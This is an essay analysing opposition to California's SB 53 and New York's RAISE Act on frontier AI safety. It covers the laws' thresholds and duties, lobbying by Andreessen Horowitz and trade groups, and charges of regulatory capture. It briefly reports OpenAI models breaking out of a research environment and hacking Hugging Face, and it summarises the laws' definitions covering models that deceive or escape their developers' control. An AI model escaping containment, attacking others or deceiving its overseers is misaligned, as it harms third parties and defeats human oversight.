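# Industry and Accelerationist Opposition to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

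## What the two laws require and why they make a test

In September 2025 California became the first US state to enact a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Both laws mainly require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

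In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have imposed safety duties, outside audits and large penalties on the same developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a long campaign by technology companies and investors. If those opponents disliked the particular terms of SB 1047, they had much less to object to in the 2025 bills. So whether they still fought, and how hard, is some evidence of what they wanted.

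The answer also bears on a dispute among critics of the AI industry. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, place two apparently hostile camps in one family of ideas: people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, whom opponents call "doomers", and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres call the family TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that run from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. According to Wikipedia's summary, they argue that both camps use imagined apocalypses and utopias to justify unlimited research and deregulation. Torres argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that accelerationists' insults against cautious people make the two sides look further apart than they are. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*,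 a reply in Asterisk, notes how little Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI may kill everyone, agrees with the investor Marc Andreessen, though the TESCREAL label covers both.

Bills are a good place to look for a real divide between the two camps, because lobbying takes money and puts reputations at risk. If both camps wanted deregulation, AI safety groups would have no reason to sponsor these bills and accelerationists would have no reason to fight them. The fight over SB 1047 is weak evidence of a divide, since almost any industry resists audits and liability. A fight that continued after the bill had been reduced to a requirement to publish some documents would be better evidence. Even that would not refute all of Gebru and Torres's claim, because two people can share a picture of the far future and still disagree completely about what a state legislature should do this year.

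### Who the opponents are

The term "industry opposition" covers four groups with different interests. The AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the largest models, and the laws bind them directly. Trade associations, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, lobby on behalf of many member companies. A laboratory and the associations can disagree about a bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and both of those associations among the groups that objected to it as written.

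Venture investors, of whom Andreessen Horowitz has been the most active on AI bills, fund startups. Neither law places any duty on investors, and few startups come near the thresholds. New York's definition of a frontier developer also excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on another company's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Direct compliance costs are therefore not an obvious explanation for investors' opposition to such laws.

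Self-described accelerationists believe that slowing AI does more harm than good. Anyone can hold that conviction, with or without a stake in the industry. Andreessen is both an investor and an accelerationist, which is one reason people confuse the labels. But a lobbyist for a chamber of commerce may be neither, and calling the whole industry accelerationist would assume the point in question.

### The compute threshold

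All of the bills define their targets by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that more capable models bring greater risk because people rely on them more heavily and because many of their skills, such as automated hacking, help attackers as well as defenders. Compute is also a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance whether a law will apply.

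California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per model parameter (an adjustable number) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure. The European Union chose 10^25, a tenth as much.

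It is less clear than it was in 2025 how many models exceed the laws' threshold of 10^26 training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. If so, it counts much the same operations as the state laws do. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it has to publish a report on a release only if that model is also above the threshold. The laws may therefore already require less than their drafters expected.

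### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The duties depend on the statute's narrow definition of "catastrophic risk", which is given in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three things: the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;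 the model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or the model escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs.

A large developer's central duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The legislature set no standard for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks. Because the attorney general can take a company to court for breaching its own framework,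 a company could in principle publish a thin framework and comply with it, but would risk legal action if it published an ambitious one and ignored it. The company must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that laboratories already commonly publish with a model.

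A frontier developer of either size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

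Companies also use powerful models internally, often before releasing them to the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

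The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent such an employee from telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and may not punish an employee who does. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

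The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large frontier developer. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that class, with revenue just over $500 million, and a negligible share for the biggest. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but the law plainly gets most of its force from something other than money, possibly publicity.

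SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) when Newsom signed the bill.

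### Four texts

SB 53 takes this form largely because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

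Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the group published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The group found that developers disclosed too little, and it favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. It considered numerical thresholds imperfect but necessary, so long as officials could revise them.

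Wiener wrote SB 53 along these lines, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a response to the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law kept the size threshold he had criticised, at the same 10^26 operations, but not the duty to prevent harm. Either the threshold had never been his main objection, or it troubled him less once it triggered lighter obligations. Legislators also weakened outside evaluation during the session by dropping a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, which left developers only to disclose how they use third parties.

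New York's bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was cut back after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a replacement that followed SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In December the sponsors settled for a version of it with some additions. The resulting amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the earlier text. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The table compares both versions with SB 53 and a late text of SB 1047, taken from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

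| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; also expensive fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; also distilled models costing over $5 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Disclosure | Public safety protocol and audit report, with redactions; yearly compliance statement to the attorney general | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Public safety protocol, with redactions; fuller version to the state on request | As SB 53, with a more detailed framework; ownership and contact details to the state |
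| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Ban on release | Yes, where there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None | Yes, where there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None based on risk; large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs in order to operate |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
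| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | Vetoed; audits and main penalties were due from 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

RAISE as passed was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, though sympathetic accounts often called it a transparency bill. Its penalties were $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047's were 10% and 30% of training cost, which comes to the same amounts for a $100 million model, the least expensive that either bill covered. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's penalties would have been ten times RAISE's. RAISE as passed also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, but the rewrite removed that provision.

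The ban in RAISE as passed is more important. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model for anything beyond development, testing and legal compliance. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a developer would have had to judge before release what risk a court might later find unreasonable.

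Someone could object to RAISE's original limit on release without objecting to publishing a safety plan. Some critics did target this part of the bill. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the discretion it gave the attorney general to decide which risks were unreasonable. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter to legislators, asked for rules against specific misuse of AI instead of broad rules on the underlying models. Opposition to RAISE before December 2025 was therefore opposition to a limit on release backed by liability, and it provides little evidence of how the same people would treat a disclosure law. Only their conduct after the bill was rewritten tests that. A cleaner test came sooner in California, because SB 53 had no ban on release when it reached its final votes in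 September 2025.

RAISE as signed still differs from SB 53 in several ways. Its incident deadline is far shorter, at 72 hours, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is three times as high, and large developers pay for a new state office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. Readers disagree about how much these differences matter. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, stress an "overwhelming convergence" that spares developers a substantial extra burden. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour rule as a marked departure that leaves companies with another unique state standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer seem closer to right about the overall burden, because a company that already has a framework for California can reuse nearly all of it, and the added work lies mostly in filing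 and faster reporting. But anyone more worried about regulators than about paperwork could fairly cite the new office as an important difference.

### What each reading predicts

Opponents may have objected to regulating AI at all, to the cost, or to states writing the rules for model development. All three explanations fit the campaign against SB 1047 equally well, but opponents' reactions to a lighter bill can help distinguish them.

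If opponents reject AI regulation as such, a bill's contents would matter little to them. They would fight a duty to publish documents nearly as hard as a ban on releasing models, perhaps arguing that the first would lead to the second. Once a law was in force, they would try to repeal or disable it, and they would object just as much to the same duties in a federal statute.

If the objection is to cost, opposition should fall as legislators remove a bill's audits, large penalties and ban on release. It should fall most among laboratories that already publish safety frameworks, and startups far below the thresholds should hardly object. Opponents concerned about cost also tend to say what would satisfy them. In California, lobbyists can formally "oppose unless amended", which means they reject a bill as written and name the changes that would end their objection. A second state that copies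 the first should meet less resistance, because the work is already done. If "cost" also includes every stricter rule that someone fears a later legislature will pass, this explanation fits any conduct and predicts nothing, so a fair test must count only the burdens in the bill itself.

On the third reading, opponents would accept rules on how companies build models if Congress wrote them. They reason that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state in effect governs the whole country. States would keep the power to punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud. Like the first reading, this one predicts steady opposition to a state bill however light it becomes. The record in Sacramento and Albany therefore cannot be used to choose between these two readings, though it can count against the cost reading. The opponents' behavior in Congress is a better test.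 Someone who objects only to state authorship should support similar duties in a federal bill. Asking for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, with no duties to replace those it removes fits the first reading much better.

This is not an experiment, because legislators and governors cut the bills partly in response to opponents' complaints. A company that goes quiet after an amendment may no longer object, or it may have won as much as it could. National politics also shifted while the bills were changing. Different groups may have different reasons for objecting. A laboratory could be concerned about its costs while an investor who backs the same campaign is concerned about the precedent.

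Silence is the hardest response to interpret. A laboratory may stay out of a fight over a bill because its trade association is already involved, because it is saving its effort for negotiations with the governor, which leave less of a public record than a committee hearing, or because it expects Congress to override the state law before compliance becomes expensive. Formal lists of supporters and opponents can also be out of date. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded positions on SB 53 on 11 September 2025, its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments published late the week before. Phillips-Robins and Singer infer from New York's move towards California's text that many companies are unlikely to lobby aggressively to abolish such rules. That is a reasonable forecast, but a company that doesn't attack a law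 itself may still be paying someone else to do so. Public support is better evidence of consent, because a company that gives it breaks with its allies and would find it awkward to campaign for repeal later.

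## The view that opponents reject AI regulation as such

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which predates these bills, is a blunt accelerationist attack on caution. Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He expects AI to save lives in medicine, on the roads and in war. He therefore argues that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths an unbuilt AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that developers should show a technology to be safe before they release it. He also says that a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society has used names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

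Anyone who accepts all of this has a reason to oppose even a light safety law like SB 53, because it requires companies to write down how they manage risk. But the argument from lives lost is much weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047. A ban on release might keep a useful model from hospitals, whereas publishing a safety plan delays a model little or not at all and so, by Andreessen's own reckoning, causes few if any deaths. A reader who opposes SB 53 on the basis of the manifesto has to suppose either that even light precautions are wrong or that they lead to heavier ones. Andreessen makes no exception for light precautions, but he does not say that every law about technology is wrong, and he discusses no AI legislation.

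The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the online effective accelerationism movement. Verdon does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Most evidence of what self-described accelerationists think of the two laws comes from general statements like Andreessen's and from the lobbying of his firm, whose staff may not share his philosophy.

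Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, argues in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025) for "permissionless innovation", under which lawmakers would presume a new technology legal unless someone clearly showed it to be dangerous, and regulators would have to prove the need for a rule. He calls the RAISE Act burdensome and fears that such laws will hurt AI startups as he thinks the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 hurt small banks. More than a thousand small banks have closed since that act, while the largest banks have grown. But small American banks had been disappearing for decades before 2010, so the comparison is weaker than he suggests. When the essay appeared on 4 September 2025, RAISE still contained its ban on release. SB 53 was days from its final votes, but McCune does not mention it.

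He does say that AI needs "smart rules", provided they govern how people use the technology. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) discussed its position in a podcast from about the same time, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* ("Little Tech" is its name for startups and small technology firms). McCune said there that he could not think of one case in which the firm was arguing for zero regulation. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, complained that almost everyone he talks to believes the firm wants none.

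### What the authors of RAISE say about their opponents

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, believes his opponents reject any regulation of AI. "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever," he told CNBC in November 2025, in an interview carried by Newsio's *The AI super PAC doesn't want there to be any regulation whatsoever* (2025). He was talking about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend without limit on elections) that had just made him its first target. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores had worked as an engineer at Palantir, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that if his opponents fear regulation by people who understand their business, "they are telling on themselves". He suggested to NOTUS, a news site, that they want "unbridled control" over work, education and much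 else because it would be worth a lot of money to them.

According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores, who took part in the negotiations, said he sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and some responded in detail. He said venture capital groups in California declined to propose changes and later paid to fight the bill. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies, which in his view flood a legislature with money once they have lost the argument. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said he had not seen opposition this intense since social media companies fought his bill on children's online safety.

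If Bores's account is fair, the refusal to negotiate is evidence that the opponents' concern was not cost, since opponents worried about cost would normally have used those drafts to ask for cheaper terms. But it does not show that the investors wanted no regulation at all. A group that objects to every rule on building models, but not to rules on using them, would also have had no edits to offer. The comparisons with tobacco, oil and social media are even weaker evidence, because they concern how hard an industry lobbies, and industries lobby hard for many reasons. Gounardes left the motive open, saying that it might be "willful ignorance" or something "more nefarious" and that the consequences would be the same.

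Supporters also pointed to how little the bill required, reasoning that companies that fight minimal rules must want no rules at all. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, said that RAISE, like SB 53, did "a simple, crucial thing". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigned for the bill, circulated a letter from parents accusing AI companies of fighting "even the most basic AI safety requirements". But RAISE still included its ban on release at the time, so it required more than the minimum. Bores was also running for Congress and stood to gain in an obvious way from having a rich opponent, though he lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had also co-sponsored RAISE, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

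Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a narrower accusation against the company. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of the state's own rules. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Brundage replied that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Brundage's accusation, unlike Bores's, is easy to check against how OpenAI treats federal bills.

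### Three different objections

The claim that the industry "opposes regulation" could mean that it holds any of three beliefs: that all AI rules are wrong, that rules on building models are wrong but rules against harmful uses are acceptable (which Andreessen Horowitz also defends as legal doctrine), or that a light rule is tolerable in itself but sets a precedent for heavier ones. All three lead to opposition to SB 53 and to RAISE as signed, so opposition to those laws doesn't show which belief an opponent holds, though its reactions to other kinds of law could.

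| Belief | Light disclosure law | New law against a harmful use of AI | Disclosure law with a firm limit on later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI rules are wrong | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Only rules on building models are wrong | Oppose | Accept | Oppose |
| Light rules lead to heavier ones | Oppose | Accept, unless it too seems likely to grow | Accept |

This test works only if the law against harmful use adds something to existing law. Perault's example in the podcast came from Colorado, where a 2024 law requires companies to assess AI systems that make important decisions. He preferred that the state declare it illegal to use AI to break its existing anti-discrimination law, which would mostly restate what is already illegal. His other suggestions on harmful use, such as more staff and technical training for enforcement agencies, would also place no new duty on anyone who builds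 a model, so an opponent of all new regulation could support every one of them. The firm would give much better evidence that it means what it says if it supported a ban on something now legal, even though the ban would hurt some of its own investments.

Perault also called existing law a good place to start but probably not the place to end, and thought it "conceivable" that progress in AI would make rules on use insufficient. His host had just remarked that large-scale AI-assisted terrorism or cybercrime seemed very far away. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). No criminal had to misuse the models for this to happen, so a policy aimed at misuse does not easily cover it. Someone who considers rules on use sufficient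 for now should at least reconsider after such an event, while someone who rejects regulation as such would see no reason to.

### The argument from precedent

Opponents fear several kinds of precedent. Perault described meetings in which officials add one disclosure requirement and then have companies do "a little bit more and a little bit more". McCune worried that SB 53 would spread. He told Reuters, in remarks reprinted by Industry Insider — California, that its "biggest danger" was that states would take the lead from the federal government and leave startups facing 50 sets of rules. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said in a joint letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that special whistleblower rules for one industry set "a poor precedent".

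McCune was right that other states would copy the law. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois took up similar bills. But near-copies such as New York's law are far less of a burden on a company than 50 unrelated regimes would be.

The evidence that light rules become stricter over time is mixed. New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's, and its new office can add to the rules. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who SB 53 covers, which gives legislators a regular occasion to widen the law. However, any expansion in California needs a legislative vote. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general redefine the covered developers by regulation, but the legislature removed that power in response to opponents' concerns. California's proposals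 also became lighter from 2024 to 2025, though only after a veto.

The main weakness of the argument from precedent is that it applies to any law. A narrow ban on AI-assisted fraud could also be expanded, yet Andreessen Horowitz does not oppose rules on use for that reason. If precedent counts only against rules on development, then the objection rests mostly on the belief that such rules are wrong. An opponent who mainly fears expansion should be able to name a safeguard, such as an expiry date, that would make the present law acceptable.

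### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, but Sacks uses it for an earlier step, in which a large company seeks rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. He held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and for the damage he said it was doing to startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature" and that companies should be open about what they build (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Clark called the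 attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

A week later, Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is less complete than he implied, since smaller frontier developers keep a few light duties. But hardly any startups are among those developers, so Sacks's charge is weak as a description of SB 53.

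Anthropic did have a competitive interest in the law, and acknowledged it in its letter of support to the California legislature. It wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading laboratories already did, and that without the law they might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic benefits if OpenAI and Google are held to the same costs it already bears. But those rivals are very large companies, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of hurting startups.

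Sacks repeated the charge a year later against a much more demanding proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Amodei's plan for a federal law, which includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His case is stronger here, because an audit can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, though small companies would face that cost only if the law covered them. The waiting period would instead hold back the leading companies and give others time to catch up. Sacks had also asked in September why the laboratories needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big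 AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply.

An exemption for small companies did not satisfy McCune, which suggests that his objection was not purely about competition. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that when Newsom signed SB 53, McCune credited it with "thoughtful provisions" for startups but still faulted it for regulating how companies develop AI. Perault had already said that such exemptions did not reassure him because he wants startups to compete at the frontier, where the rules would reach them. RAISE as passed could have reached startups early because it had no revenue threshold. Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory without revenue, as one it would probably have covered. Perault's point has less force against SB 53, since a company with $500 million in revenue is no longer like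 the five people in a garage for whom McCune says he speaks.

The trade associations made the opposite complaint about the same exemption. In a joint letter, they argued that SB 53 should not exempt small developers, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. This may be a sincere concern about risk, and the working group's report had raised it too. Large companies would also make this argument if they wanted their smaller competitors to face the same requirements. Industry opponents of SB 53 therefore disagreed about whether it was too hard or too easy on startups.

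Sacks's objections on principle are difficult to separate from his concerns about competition, because he believes that regulation tends to protect incumbents. Amodei said in August 2026 that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation this way, and that the truth depends on what a given rule contains. Kahn reports that Sacks replied that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and that models would queue for testing and approval while China accepted no such constraint. Exempting startups would not remove this objection, which is one of principle. But it is an objection to licensing, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE as signed requires developers to wait for approval of a model.

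## The view that opponents object to the cost

An opponent can accept that AI needs rules and still think that a disclosure law costs more than it is worth. Andreessen Horowitz made this case in April 2025, when legislators around the country were proposing that AI developers disclose their training data, label AI-generated content and report on safety tests. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that if a state can punish a company for an inaccurate or incomplete disclosure, the company has to pay people to prevent errors, which can be "extraordinarily expensive". A large company may have thousands of lawyers for this work, while a startup may not have one. The work takes a bigger share of the startup's time and money, so Perault expects the largest companies to gain ground.

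This argument does not fit SB 53 well, because only large frontier developers face the law's penalties. SB 53 as enacted also exempts false statements about catastrophic risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The argument would be a good one against a law that punished every developer for its mistakes. Perault was writing about proposals in general, months before SB 53 took its final form, and he gave no figure for their cost.

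### Andreessen Horowitz's fact sheet

Perault proposed an alternative called "AI Model Facts", a short sheet to help people choose and use a model. Axios reported that the firm was pitching it to policymakers around the country. A developer would publish a sheet with each new model and update it if it learned that material information had changed or was wrong. The requirement would apply to developers of base models, the general models that others adapt, but not to startups that fine-tune them. The table compares the sheet with SB 53's transparency report.

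| | AI Model Facts | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes |
| Supported languages | Yes | Yes |
| Company details | Location of headquarters | Website and a way to contact the company |
| Terms | Links to the terms of service and any content or privacy policies | General restrictions on use |
| Knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data ends) | Yes | No |
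| Scores on standard benchmarks | Possibly, if the tests are well established and cheap to run | No |
| Types of output | No | Yes |
| Intended uses | No | Yes |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | No | Summaries, from large developers only |
| Who must publish | Any developer of a base model | Developers above 10^26 operations |

Apart from the risk assessments, the fact sheet in Andreessen Horowitz's plan and the report required by SB 53 are about equally short. The firm's plan would apply to more companies, because it has no threshold for compute or revenue. A startup that trained its own base model with 10^25 operations would have to publish a fact sheet under the plan but nothing under SB 53. The firm therefore can't be objecting to SB 53 because of what the report would cost startups. The disagreement is over risk assessments, which only large developers have to summarize.

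Perault discussed these assessments in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He thought they would not help consumers choose a model, and he doubted that publishing safety protocols would prevent many accidents. If it prevented very few, he said, the duty would burden development without much benefit. The host, Nathan Labenz, agreed that such documents were a weak barrier, but thought their purpose was to avoid "flying blind". The California legislature's stated purpose is closer to Labenz's view, since it wrote in its findings of informing the government and the public, and consumers choosing a model are a small part of that audience. Perault's doubt about accidents is reasonable, but it concerns the law's benefits and would apply even if compliance were cheap.

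He also said in the interview that if the goal was to cover companies that could afford compliance, a revenue threshold was clearly the right tool. SB 53 has such a threshold for its main duties.

### The First Amendment

Perault also made a constitutional argument based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. He said courts mainly allow states to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cited two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court struck down a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, and blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Perault argued that requiring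 a developer to forecast future safety risks would likewise force it to "express a view" on a disputed subject.

This is a better argument against SB 53 than the one about expense, because a summary of catastrophic risk involves a good deal of judgement. But it has little to do with cost, which matters only to whether a duty is unduly burdensome. a16z's *AI and the First Amendment* tries to connect the two by suggesting that a mandate may be unconstitutional if its costs make it harder for a company to compete with larger rivals. A startup could not easily make that claim about SB 53's risk assessments, since it does not have to publish any. If a court struck down the requirement, the benefit would go to companies such as Google and OpenAI.

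First Amendment law on AI transparency requirements is unsettled. The AI company xAI has challenged a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, and the case had reached the Ninth Circuit by June 2026. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) call California an early test case. In the version published by LawAI, they conclude that AI transparency laws remain viable but that the doctrine is becoming less predictable.

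### Open models

A law can also impose costs on companies it does not cover. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of more than 190 companies, universities and other organizations, promotes open models, whose published weights anyone can download, change and run. In a letter to New York's legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, two days before the legislature passed RAISE, it predicted that the bill would act as "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models" in the state.

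The Alliance objected mainly to the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and to a related duty to put safeguards in place. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the user, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The Alliance therefore expected developers of open models to prohibit their use in New York. Startups there would have to pay for something they could otherwise get free, or use an older model.

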